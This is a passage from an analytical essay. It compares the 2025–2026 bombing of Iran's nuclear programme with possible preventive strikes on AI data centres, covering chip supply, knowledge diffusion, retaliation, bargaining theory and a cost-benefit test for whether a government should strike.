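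This is the time Iran would need to build a bomb after deciding to, which is different from the delay described for Iraq. It does not shrink while Iran does nothing. If Iran had started in July 2025, it could have had a weapon by the middle of 2026, but it apparently did not start. If Iran would never have built a bomb anyway, the strikes did not delay one.

### The scientists

Israel killed several nuclear scientists on the opening night. Its military named nine, including physicists, nuclear engineers and specialists in chemistry and materials. Later that month Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, said at least 14 had been killed. The best known was Fereydoun Abbasi, who had survived an assassination attempt in 2010 and then run Iran's atomic energy organisation. Another, Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, was a theoretical physicist and the president of a large university.

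Israel said these people had worked on the weapon itself, not just on enrichment. Zarka told the Associated Press that losing the whole group at once would set the programme back by years. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American non-proliferation official, told the agency that Iran had deputies who were less qualified but would finish the work eventually, and that the blueprints would still be there.

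The earlier killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments regarded as the head of Iran's past weapons work, is weak support for Fitzpatrick. Fakhrizadeh died in an ambush in November 2020, and less than five months later Iran was enriching uranium to 60% for the first time. But enrichment was not his job, so that progress does not show that anybody could replace him.

Albright thinks the 2025 killings made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. He accepts that bombing cannot destroy knowledge but says that "know-how certainly can be destroyed", according to the Miami Herald. This is the same distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge, and he may well be right about warheads. If Iran did stop working on them in 2003, the people with practical experience were few and growing old, and they had little chance to train successors. MacKenzie and Spinardi would expect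 such a group to be vulnerable.

There are reasons to be cautious, though. The long run of successful first nuclear tests suggests that a simple design tolerates a fair amount of error. Nobody outside Iran knows what the dead scientists had written down or whom they had taught. Their deaths also did little to set back enrichment, which employs far more people. The Israeli institute INSS (2025) judged that Iran's capacity to make centrifuges had suffered but that its "extensive knowledge and experience in this field remain intact".

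### "You cannot disinvent this"

Grossi made the best-known statement of the knowledge argument in a CBS interview at the end of June 2025. He said that Iran could have a few groups of centrifuges enriching uranium again within months, and that nobody could undo the knowledge it had. "You cannot disinvent this," he said. David Lammy, then Britain's foreign secretary, similarly told Parliament that strikes could not destroy what Iran had learned over several decades.

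The usual reply is that a country cannot enrich uranium with knowledge alone. The Jerusalem Post reported that Iran had made "zero progress" towards restoring its ability to enrich uranium. It said the strikes had buried the plants under so much rubble that Iran had decided to build new ones instead, even if they took years. The newspaper argued that Iran could do little with its 60% enriched uranium until it spent billions of dollars on centrifuges and weapons development.

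Events so far favour the reply. The months Grossi mentioned have long passed and nobody has found a working plant, although he was describing what Iran could do rather than predicting that it would.

However, the reply applies more strongly to a large arsenal than to one bomb. Rebuilding an industry like the one Iran lost would cost billions of dollars, but finishing the enrichment of uranium already at 60% would take far fewer machines, and Iran may have had enough of them in storage. It would still have to turn the uranium into metal and build a working weapon, and the strikes made both harder. American intelligence presumably considered all this when it estimated 9 to 12 months rather than several years.

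### A second war and the same estimate

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, less than two weeks after Grossi took part in talks between Washington and Tehran. Iranian drones damaged Amazon's data centres during this war. American forces concentrated on Iran's conventional military, its leaders and its arms industry. Israel also struck several nuclear sites, including a uranium-processing plant in late March.

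After two months of this, American agencies still thought Iran would need 9 to 12 months to build a bomb. One reason is that the Americans had mostly aimed at other things. Another, according to some analysts, is that few major nuclear targets were left that anyone could destroy easily and safely. Eric Brewer, who once led American intelligence assessments of Iran's programme, said that as far as anyone knew Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably buried too deep for American bombs to reach. Officials had considered sending troops to fetch it.

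The first campaign had destroyed the large, fragile, visible part of the programme, and what remained was small, portable and underground. The second campaign therefore gained little, for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

Some dispute that the second war achieved so little. According to *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026), a May 2026 assessment by Albright's institute found a major setback to Iran's ability to develop a weapon, partly because the strikes had killed more key personnel. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, has argued that Iran is less dangerous because it can no longer defend its nuclear sites if it rushes for a bomb. These views could both be consistent with the intelligence estimate, which concerns the shortest possible time to a bomb. That time may not change much when a design team loses experience, even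 if the bomb becomes less likely to work, and the estimate leaves out the chance that another attack interrupts the project.

The fighting did not settle what would happen to Iran's enriched uranium. After a truce in April, the United States and Iran agreed a memorandum in June under which Iran would at least dilute it (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026). Fighting resumed on 8 July. By 21 November the two sides were negotiating again, but the talks had stalled over the stockpile, and mediators warned that the war might restart (Webindia123, *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict*, 2026). Iran refuses to send the uranium abroad (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

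### What inspectors can no longer see

Before the strikes, IAEA inspectors visited Iran's enrichment plants and measured its uranium. Under the agency's guidelines, they should check highly enriched uranium every month, but they have not checked Iran's since June 2025.

By November 2025, inspectors had returned to many of the sites that the attacks had not damaged, Grossi told the IAEA board (2025). The war that began in February 2026 then stopped all inspections in the country. In June, the IAEA (2026) made a routine visit to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Bushehr was still the only place it inspected in the quarter before its November board meeting, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

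Grossi said that the June memorandum would bring inspectors back to the enrichment sites, but Tehran insisted that the key ones would stay closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*.

The clearest example of what the attackers gave up is the inspection of Iran's fourth enrichment plant, which was arranged for 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report in which the agency admits that it still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether there is nuclear material inside, both of which a visit one day earlier would have established.

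Each side blames the other for this. In *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, Najafi (2025), Iran's envoy to the agency, blamed the American and Israeli attacks. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied a year later that no technical obstacle now prevents inspections and that Iran is "stonewalling". Both sides are partly right. The attacks ended the inspections, but Iran has since found advantages in keeping inspectors away, because an enemy would struggle to bomb its uranium without knowing where it is.

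Iran has been through two bombing campaigns but, unlike Iraq after its defeat in 1991, has not had to let inspectors in. Outsiders now know less about its uranium than they did before the first campaign.

### Signs of rebuilding

With so little access, outsiders rely mainly on satellite images. Images from January 2026 showed new roofs over bombed buildings at Natanz and Isfahan, and a cleared path through the ruins of another building at Isfahan, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Site* (2026). The roofs hide whatever is happening beneath them, so outsiders cannot tell repair from salvage. In February the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic near the Isfahan tunnels and activity at Natanz and Fordow that it could not identify, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*.

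The largest project is at Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex about a mile from Natanz that the attackers did not visibly hit in June 2025. Iran said in 2020 that the complex would house a factory that could assemble several thousand centrifuges a year. Albright's institute thinks the halls are big enough for an enrichment plant too. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) found more construction there in 2026 than in any earlier year. In July Trump threatened to bomb the site.

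This is good evidence that Iran is building somewhere safer, but not that it has resumed enrichment. Work on the tunnels began years before the strikes. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's Pickaxe Mountain remains a top nuclear concern amid Trump's threat* notes that it is unclear whether the site is operating or whether a strike on it would succeed. When a reporter asked about the construction in 2025, Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said that satellite pictures could not settle the matter and that inspectors should come and look, although CSIS pointed out that his government was keeping them out at the time.

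Iran's intentions are even harder to judge. Braut-Hegghammer's hypothesis implies that bombing a country with a nuclear programme this advanced may push it into building a weapon it had not yet decided to build. Some evidence is consistent with this. Iran has kept its uranium through two wars, and the strikes of February 2026 killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. His son and successor, Mojtaba, may not feel bound by that ruling.

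Other evidence suggests that Iran is holding back out of caution. Officials who spoke to The Jerusalem Post in the summer of 2026 believed that Iran might neither build more centrifuges nor give up its uranium, keeping its options open. A government that expects more air raids has good reason not to build a new plant that its enemies might detect. If that is why Iran has held back, the threat of further strikes has restrained it more than the loss of its machines, and the restraint may last only as long as the threat. Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*, thinks the capability is "largely still there".

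Eighteen months without visible enrichment is also too short a period to be reassuring. Eighteen months after the raid on Osirak, Iraq's secret weapons programme was already more than a year old, and inspectors had not noticed it.

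## Where the comparison with nuclear programmes holds and where it fails

After two bombing campaigns, Iran had few working centrifuges, but it probably still had most of its enriched uranium and nearly all its engineers. Anyone who uses Iran as a guide to AI has to decide what corresponds to the centrifuges and what corresponds to the uranium. Chips probably don't correspond to the uranium, although that is the usual comparison, and making this mistake affects what one expects a strike to do.

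These are the differences that matter most to an attacker:

| Feature | Nuclear programme | AI programme | Effect on strikes against AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Bomb-grade material, which almost nobody will sell | Advanced chips, which many countries can buy or rent | Less effective, unless suppliers cut the target off |
| Visibility | Enrichment plants can be small and hidden | Giant data centres are obvious, but progress inside them is not | Easier to hit, harder to time |
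| Sites and owners | A few sites, usually state-owned | Often dozens of sites, mostly private | Less effective |
| Civilian use | Separable from weapons work | The same chips do both | Less effective and harder to justify |
| Openness | Secret weapon designs | Many published methods and some downloadable models | Less effective |
| Life of the hardware | Decades | A few years at the frontier | A single strike fades sooner, but a cut in supply hurts sooner |
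| Threshold | A first bomb | Mostly a continuous climb | Less decisive |

### Whether chips are like uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". They argue that both are hard to make, and that compute largely determines what an AI can do, much as the quantity of fissile material affects a bomb's yield. Under their scheme, sellers would need a licence naming the recipient of each chip, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres and check that owners had scrapped the chips they declared obsolete.

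The scheme is meant to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states, not from China. It could succeed at that and still do little to stop a great power from replacing what it lost in a strike.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) draws the analogy more carefully. A chip processes data as a centrifuge processes uranium, so the chip corresponds to the centrifuge and the data centre to the enrichment plant. The finished model would then be the enriched uranium.

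This version fits the Iranian case better, because Iran lost centrifuges but kept its enriched uranium, much as an AI developer with good backups would lose chips but keep its model weights. But a few centrifuges could finish enriching that uranium, and this would only have to be done once, whereas model weights need chips every time anyone uses them. In this respect, destroying the machines does more harm to an AI programme than to a nuclear one.

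Chips also look easier to control than nuclear equipment. Sastry and colleagues point out that each dual-use good that nuclear suppliers have agreed to control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in chip production depend on a single company. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) accordingly describes the United States and its allies as having a "chokehold on compute".

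*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that this control over chips is incomplete and won't last. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that chips give off no radiation, so border detectors cannot find them. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI compute, whereas no country is known to have obtained anything like that share of its bomb material from smugglers.

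Another difference is that a country can rent AI chips abroad, and a rented chip does everything an owned one does. Commercial enrichment plants also serve foreign customers, but they sell reactor fuel, which needs much more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb. After a strike, a country with friendly neighbours or good shell companies could resume some of its AI work abroad within weeks. To prevent this, the attacker would need the cooperation of cloud companies and chip sellers in many countries, or would have to coerce them.

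### What an attacker can see

Sarah Kreps, who co-wrote the statistical studies of attacks on nuclear programmes, argues in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that nuclear systems suited treaties because they were "hardware-bound, visible, and countable", whereas code can be copied, concealed or disclosed selectively. She is writing about verification, but an attacker has the same problem. It can count buildings without learning how good the models inside them are. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, adds that arms control has relied on visible tests, quantities or use. Seismographs around the world can detect a nuclear test, but a training run can finish without any outsider noticing.

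Kreps's contrast fits missiles better than it fits the factories used to make a bomb. In 1991 American planners did not know about many of Iraq's nuclear sites, and the IAEA still cannot say exactly where Iran's fourth enrichment plant is. A centrifuge hall that could make enough uranium for one bomb a year needs a few hundred kilowatts of electricity, while the largest AI site has a capacity of about a thousand megawatts, thousands of times as much. Belfield illustrates how conspicuous AI sites and their power supplies can be with a photograph of a 960-megawatt Amazon campus beside the nuclear power station that supplies it. Kreps herself suggests that tracking energy use and compute could reveal a good deal about what a country is developing.

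An attacker would find a giant data centre more easily than a centrifuge plant, but would know less about when to attack it and what the attack had achieved.

Even the buildings may become less conspicuous. Ansari reviews training methods that need so little communication between chips that distant sites can train a model together over ordinary internet connections. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents, and the machines training one of them, INTELLECT-1, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. Kimi K3 has 280 times as many weights as the largest of these models, and it is unclear whether the methods can keep up as frontier models grow. If they can, a leading AI project might resemble Iraq's dispersed programme of 1991 more than the single reactor of 1981.

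### Many owners and many uses

Iran had nearly 22,000 centrifuges at its main sites, while the United States has more than five million GPUs dedicated to AI, according to a rough estimate by Pruet and colleagues. Private companies own most of these GPUs and do most AI development. According to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), firms worldwide built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. Competing firms duplicate a lot of one another's work, which is wasteful in peacetime, but it means that if a strike destroyed one laboratory, others would still have its skills.

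Private ownership has a disadvantage for the defender too. A government would have to take the surviving chips from companies before it could pool them, whereas Iraq's government already owned everything in its nuclear programme.

Civilian use makes it harder to choose a target. Klyman and Piliero note that a country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel. The United States has pursued energy agreements with nearly 50 countries on that basis. AI has no such dividing line, because a model that helps chemists design drugs might also help terrorists make a neurotoxin.

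Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, say this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look almost identical from outside, so inspectors would need access to code, data and internal systems. Vaynman and Volpe contrast this with the IAEA's visits to nuclear power stations, which revealed little about a country's conventional forces. Inspecting a leading AI laboratory could expose both military and commercial secrets.

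An attacker trying to hit only the dangerous project would face the same difficulty with less information. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power draw and network traffic. That result came from clouds whose operators cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their work. An attacker cannot tell AI training from a climate simulation by electricity use alone, and so might spare the dangerous project out of caution or destroy a country's payment systems along with its AI research.

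Inspections after a strike would be harder for AI than for a nuclear programme. Iraq's nuclear programme ended for good only when inspectors with wide powers could search its nuclear sites, which they could do without taking over its economy. An equivalent regime for AI would have to monitor banks, universities and hospitals, so a defeated government would resist it more and inspectors would be less certain of their findings.

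Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree to mark military AI systems, perhaps by giving them distinct hardware. That could help with weapons already in service, but not much with the strike Stokes has in mind, because the model that became AGI would probably begin on the same commercial chips as other AI models.

Openness also makes strikes on AI data centres less effective, more because of released models than published papers. Sastry and colleagues point to historical cases in which information about weapon design was not enough to produce a bomb. Open weights give a recipient much more than design information, since someone with moderate skill can run the model without repeating its expensive training.

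### Hardware that goes out of date

Nuclear materials and machinery stay useful for decades or longer. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. The uranium that France shipped to Iraq in 1980 was still good enough in 1990 for Saddam Hussein's rushed attempt to build a bomb. Iran's most basic centrifuge is based on a European design from the 1970s.

AI chips keep working for years too, but leading models need more compute each year. If that amount keeps tripling annually, a stock of chips that is just large enough today will be a ninth of what a developer needs in two years.

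The damage from a single raid matters less with each new delivery of chips, but a cut in supply hurts an AI programme much sooner than a nuclear one. Iran can store its uranium for twenty years and lose almost nothing. If a country hid 100,000 chips in a mountain for five years, they would be too outdated to compete at the frontier. They would still be useful for a fixed task, such as running a model that can already help design a weapon, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues want inspectors to verify that owners scrap old chips.

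### A first bomb or a continuous climb

AI Frontiers argues that nuclear weapons are unusual because even an old, crude one transforms a state's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. If so, delaying an AI programme achieves less than delaying a nuclear one. A two-year delay to a country's first bomb leaves it with no bomb during that time, but if its next AI model is two years late, its army and hackers can still use the last one.

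A continuous climb also leaves the attacker without a deadline. Nuclear planners talk about "breakout time", the shortest time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. They can estimate it because they know from physics roughly how much uranium a bomb takes. Nobody knows how much compute AGI takes, and Pruet and colleagues list the scale of computing needed to reach key thresholds among the questions that AI laboratories still have to answer.

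People who favour strikes can reply that superintelligence would be a threshold, and a more important one than the first bomb. AI Frontiers accepts that it might give its creator a lasting advantage, but calls the concept ambiguous and unproven. If AI systems can take over AI research and multiply its speed, a delay of a few months just before that point could matter more than any delay achieved at Osirak. If progress stays gradual, the attacker would be risking a war to make its rival somewhat worse at many things for a while.

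### Two hypothetical targets

The differences matter more for some countries than for others. Two hypothetical countries each have a million AI chips. One makes its own, producing 50,000 advanced chips a month. It has 20 laboratories and spreads its chips evenly over 40 sites. The other imports its chips, has one national project and keeps 800,000 of the chips in one place. After an attack, its suppliers stop selling to it, and smugglers bring in 10,000 chips a month.

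Destroying ten of the chipmaker's sites would remove a quarter of its chips, which its factories would replace in five months. A single raid that destroyed the importer's main site would remove four-fifths of its chips, and smugglers would need 80 months to replace them.

Surviving knowledge shortens both recoveries. Suppose algorithmic efficiency was tripling every year before the attack, and research slows according to Greenblatt's formula as compute for experiments shrinks. The chipmaker then regains its old effective compute in about two months, and the importer in about a year and a half. Research therefore contributes far more to the importer's recovery than smuggling does, which supports the knowledge-diffusion argument. But a rival that started level with the importer and kept growing at the frontier rate would by then have nearly 30 times its starting effective compute. A rival of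 the chipmaker would have gained only about 40 or 50% by the time the chipmaker recovered.

The knowledge-diffusion argument is much stronger for the country that makes its own chips than for the one that imports them. Researchers in both countries still have their knowledge after a strike. But in the chipmaking country, researchers at 19 other laboratories know most of what those at any one laboratory know, and thousands of engineers have the tacit skill to make more chips. In the importing country, one team has nearly all the practical experience, and nobody knows how to make replacement chips.

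The chipmaker is vulnerable if its advanced chips all come from one or two factories. An attacker would do better to destroy those than its data centres. The chipmaker would then have to rely on its existing stock until its engineers rebuilt the factories, which would probably take years. Similarly, Iran made its own centrifuges, but the 2025 strikes destroyed much of its ability to make new ones. It is not known to have resumed enrichment, though fear of another attack may explain part of that. The importer's best option would be to rent compute abroad.

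No leading AI power matches either country exactly. The United States has many laboratories and sites, and Mueller thinks the size and diversity of its AI industry already make it difficult to attack effectively. But it depends on Taiwan for most of its best chips, and it could become more vulnerable if it adopted some Americans' proposal for a state-led "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a single compound in the desert would be easy to watch by satellite and to attack.

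Like the chipmaker, China has several strong laboratories and perhaps dozens of large sites, although Mueller describes its AI effort as more centrally controlled than America's. Its chip supply is closer to the importer's, but how close is disputed. Ansari cites one assessment that puts Chinese chipmaking generations behind in key segments, and another that finds some Chinese chips approaching parity with recent Western designs. In Ansari's rough projection, today's concentration of advanced chipmaking could erode by about 2032 or last until about 2036. The knowledge argument therefore applies only partly to China now and will probably apply more fully each year. This gives a government inclined to strike a reason to do it soon, and fear of a closing window has long been a motive for preventive war.

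### Which nuclear findings carry over

The finding that outside suppliers matter applies best to data centres. Syria could not easily rebuild a reactor that depended on North Korea, and a country that imports its chips would similarly struggle to replace lost computing power if sellers and cloud companies refused to deal with it. The need for sustained pressure also applies. The Allies had to attack the Norwegian heavy-water plant several times, and the need is probably greater with data centres because their owners can replace destroyed hardware with better hardware.

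Strikes on AI data centres would also spare whatever is small and portable, as the bombing of Iran's nuclear programme did. Code, weights and people are easier to move than Iran's 440 kilograms of uranium, and weights can also be copied by their owner.

Estimates of how long a strike would delay AI development have to be based on chip deliveries and research speed, not on the delays seen in nuclear programmes. A nuclear setback of nine months or five years reflects how long it takes to build reactors, spin centrifuges and solve problems of weapon design, none of which an AI developer has to do. The ending of Iraq's nuclear programme is also of limited use as a model, because it relied on inspectors who could tell weapons work from ordinary activity.

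The Osirak strike's effect on Saddam's determination is evidence about how governments react to being bombed, rather than how a technology works. Nothing about chips suggests that a government would react differently if its AI data centres were bombed. The four countries in the statistical record were also much weaker targets than China would be, and none of them had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

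## How a struck state would respond, and whether a delay is worth its price

China could respond to an attack on its data centres with nuclear weapons, or it could rebuild. The last premise of the knowledge-diffusion argument is that the people with the knowledge have the means and the will to use it again. The means depend mostly on chips, and the will on politics, especially whether an attack makes their government more determined or more cautious.

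### Rebuilding, hiding and hitting back

The government's quickest response would be to take over the surviving chips and give most of them to one project, which could make up for much of the loss. An attack would make this politically easier, since companies that would normally resist would find it hard to refuse during a war.

The government would probably also stop building giant data centres in the open. Moving to scattered or underground sites would add to the delay at first, but it would make a second attack less effective and its results harder to assess. Iraq similarly dispersed its nuclear work after the attack on Osirak.

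Chinese developers publish many of their methods and give away the weights of some of the world's best models. After an attack, their government would have an obvious reason to stop them. Stopping them would at first hurt foreign developers more than Chinese ones, because Chinese researchers could still read foreign papers. The attacker would also lose information. Outsiders judge China's progress largely by testing the models it releases, so a government deciding whether to strike again would have to rely on its spies.

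The struck state would probably also put its surviving chips to different work. A government that expects a war needs cyber operations and weapons research more than chatbots, so a strike could slow a country's general AI progress while speeding up the military uses that the attacker feared most. Safety might also suffer, because a war seems unlikely to ease the fierce competition among AI companies. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that this competition already leads them to cut corners on safety and security.

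Retaliation is the most dangerous response. In the same collection, Mueller argues that a state cannot deter strikes on its AI industry just by threatening to retaliate in kind, because a rival that was losing the race might willingly give up its own data centres to destroy the leader's. He compares this to trading a rook for a queen. If an American strike on China raised the ratio of compute between them from Parrack's nine to one to 90 to one, China could restore the old ratio by destroying 90% of America's chips, though both countries would then have lost most of their chips.

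China probably couldn't do that with conventional weapons. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from the RAND research institute, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. China would therefore be more likely to retaliate against something else, such as the American bases that Hu Xijin suggested, which could turn a limited strike into a general war. Mueller expects nuclear arsenals to discourage large attacks on either country's AI industry, and an attack on dozens of sites in mainland China would be both large and unambiguous. He also thinks that some attacks are too small or ambiguous to risk a nuclear response, but that nobody can be sure in advance where the threshold lies.

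### When a government might give up

A strike could instead drive away private investors, particularly in the United States, and a government short of money or chips might not replace them.

Leaders might also accept limits on AI to avoid another attack. Delaney estimates a chance of about 60% that Washington would back down if China sabotaged American AI development. He argues that American voters care much more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating China, and that both countries could survive and prosper under a negotiated slowdown. However, he admits that hawks might win the argument by presenting any concession as weakness.

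Delaney also points out that a target is more likely to accept limits if the attacker accepts them too. A China worried enough about superintelligence to sabotage American projects would probably be willing to restrain its own. If China instead kept racing, its attacks would be likely to provoke escalation. The same should hold with the roles reversed. A country that gave in to Yudkowsky's ban would at least know that nobody else was building superintelligence. But in Stokes's scenario, the United States would bomb China's data centres to reach AGI first, so China would have very little reason to stop.

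If the attacker strikes to win a race, the fourth premise looks fairly safe as far as the target's will is concerned. It is much less certain if the attacker offers the target a deal that both would have to keep.

### Why states fight over future power

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that agree on who would win should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of a strong state with an 80% chance of beating a weak one. If the two divided what they disputed about 80 to 20, each would get roughly what it could expect from a war, without the destruction.

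The political scientist James Fearon described two obstacles that can prevent such a settlement in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). One is secret information. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan and refused to compromise, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were about even. Japan knew more about its own army but had no good way to prove its strength. Russia would not have believed a mere announcement, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder for Japan. A government with a powerful secret AI model would have a similar problem, since it could hardly prove what the model can do without letting its rival examine it.

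The other obstacle is that states cannot always trust each other to keep an agreement, even when they fully know each other's strength and aims. This is the usual explanation of preventive war. A rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future power, and a declining state would like to accept. But both know that nothing will hold the rising state to its promise once it is dominant, as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains. The declining state may therefore fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

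Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple version of the mathematics. Suppose that the rising state's chance of winning a war will soon go up by Δ, and that a war destroys a fraction d of whatever the two states are fighting over. If both care enough about the future, the declining state prefers to fight now when

Δ × (1 − d) > d

A declining state benefits from fighting now instead of later only if it gains more than the war would destroy. If a war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, the rival's chance of winning must be about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If it would destroy 40%, the rise must exceed 67 points. If it would destroy half or more, no shift in power is large enough, because a probability cannot rise by more than 100 points. This is a strong reason for two countries with large nuclear arsenals not to fight a preventive war.

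This model assumes that a war settles the dispute permanently. A strike on data centres may only delay the shift in power by a few months or years, so the attacker gains less. But a strike might not lead to a full war, so the expected harm to the attacker is also lower.

The speed of the shift also matters, because Powell shows that bargaining breaks down when power shifts a lot in a short time. He also describes a later result of Fearon's about concessions that make the other side stronger, such as giving up land that matters militarily. If power changes smoothly as the land changes hands, the states never fight, because the side losing ground always finds one more small concession no worse than a war. Gradual progress in AI could work the same way, with no single advance big enough to be worth fighting over. An intelligence recursion would be the kind of sudden jump that makes war more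 likely.

In these models the shift in power happens on its own, but in reality a government usually chooses to bring it about. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that if rivals could clearly see a state starting a dangerous weapons programme, they could credibly threaten to attack, and the state would not start. They therefore expect preventive wars to happen mainly when rivals cannot see clearly, which means some will be mistakes. Their main example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

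In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe (2016) model when a state would attack a rival's weapons programme that it can observe only through imperfect intelligence. The state has little reason to attack while success seems distant, but is tempted to once it believes the programme is nearly finished. Its decision therefore depends on an estimate that could be badly wrong. AI presents the same problem, since outsiders cannot tell how close a rival is to AGI.

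### Whether anyone could promise restraint

The United States could try to convince other countries that it would not use AI to threaten their survival, a problem Patell and Guest (2026) examine in *Demonstrating Restraint*. It could give itself reasons to keep such a promise, for example by making it in public, so that breaking it would damage its reputation, or by agreeing to pay a fine if it broke it. But a state with an overwhelming advantage might not care about its reputation, and a fine that looks enormous today might look trivial after AI had multiplied the size of the economy. Even if Chinese leaders trusted the current American president, they would have no reason to trust the next one, or to assume that either would behave the same way once they had so much power.

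Patell and Guest conclude that a credible promise would be very hard to make if everyone were certain that the United States was about to gain such an advantage. They are more hopeful about the real situation, in which China may doubt that AI can give anyone such an advantage, that the United States will get it, or that Washington would use it to destroy the Chinese state. A government with these doubts needs only enough reassurance to make war look like the worse gamble. China might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise would have to hold for only a few years.

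If a government bombed its rival's data centres to secure a lead, its promise to use that lead with restraint would be much less credible.

### How likely a preventive attack is

The most direct study of this question is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025). They judge that a preventive war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to start such a war to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to prevent a rival's. The published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

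In his newsletter *Import AI 430*, Jack Clark (2025) of Anthropic quotes the four variables behind this judgement: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well each way of preventing it would work, the drawbacks of each, and whether leaders believe conflict with the rival is inevitable. An attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect the first country to get it to keep its lead. They would also have to believe that force could work without starting a general war.

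If Burdette and Demelash are right about monopolies, the United States would be more likely to attack Chinese data centres after reaching AGI than when it is about to come second, the situation Stokes describes. Although a state about to lose everything seems to have the stronger motive, a state that already has AGI knows what it stands to lose and may think its new weapons and defences will protect it from retaliation.

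Others think the risk is higher. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two obstacles to superintelligence and sees a significant risk of war before any state builds it. Delaney gives numbers for the case in which the United States leads:

- There is about a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless.
- If so, there is about a 60% chance that China will sabotage American AI seriously enough to delay it by at least six months.
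- If that happens, there is about a 60% chance that the United States will back down.

Multiplying all three gives about 25%, his estimate of the chance that the threat or use of sabotage will slow AI development in the way MAIM predicts. His figures also imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China will carry out serious sabotage and the United States will not back down, the outcome most likely to lead to war. These are one analyst's guesses, and they cover all sabotage, from hacking upwards, so the chance of an air or missile attack should be lower. Burdette and Demelash could accept these numbers and still call war unlikely.

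A struck state's response would depend heavily on what its leaders believe about AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the arrival of an AGI. Those who thought AGI gave the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though this meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Responding that hastily is dangerous when the evidence is poor.

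Fearon thinks the fear behind such responses is exaggerated. In his 2025 chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI would be very unlikely to let a state destroy all of a well-prepared enemy's nuclear weapons in one attack, or block every way of delivering a bomb, and that nobody could test such a plan realistically in advance. A country with AGI could become much richer and win more conventional battles, but would gain only limited power to coerce a nuclear-armed state. If he is right, the United States and China each have less to fear from the other building AGI first than supporters of strikes suppose.

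Leaders could act on the fear anyway. Mueller stresses that their beliefs matter more than the facts, but he also thinks Chinese leaders may not share this fear. They might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, copy its methods and try to put them to better use. In that case, an attack would destroy the work they hoped to copy.

### A simple test

A government could weigh a strike with the following rule, in which a "decisive lead" means an advantage so large that the rival could impose its will on everyone else. It should strike only if

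(fall in the chance that the rival gains a decisive lead) × (loss if it does) > (chance of war) × (cost of war) + other costs

Suppose that a strike would cut the rival's chance of a decisive lead from 30% to 20% but have a 20% chance of starting a war, and that a decisive lead and a war would each be a loss of 100. The strike would reduce the expected loss from a decisive lead by 10 (0.10 × 100) but add an expected loss of 20 from war (0.20 × 100), so the government should not strike, even before it counts any other harms.

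The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves other costs at zero.

| Changed assumption | Gain | Cost | Strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | No |
| The strike cuts the rival's chance to 5% | 25 | 20 | Yes |
| The chance of war is only 5% | 10 | 5 | Yes |
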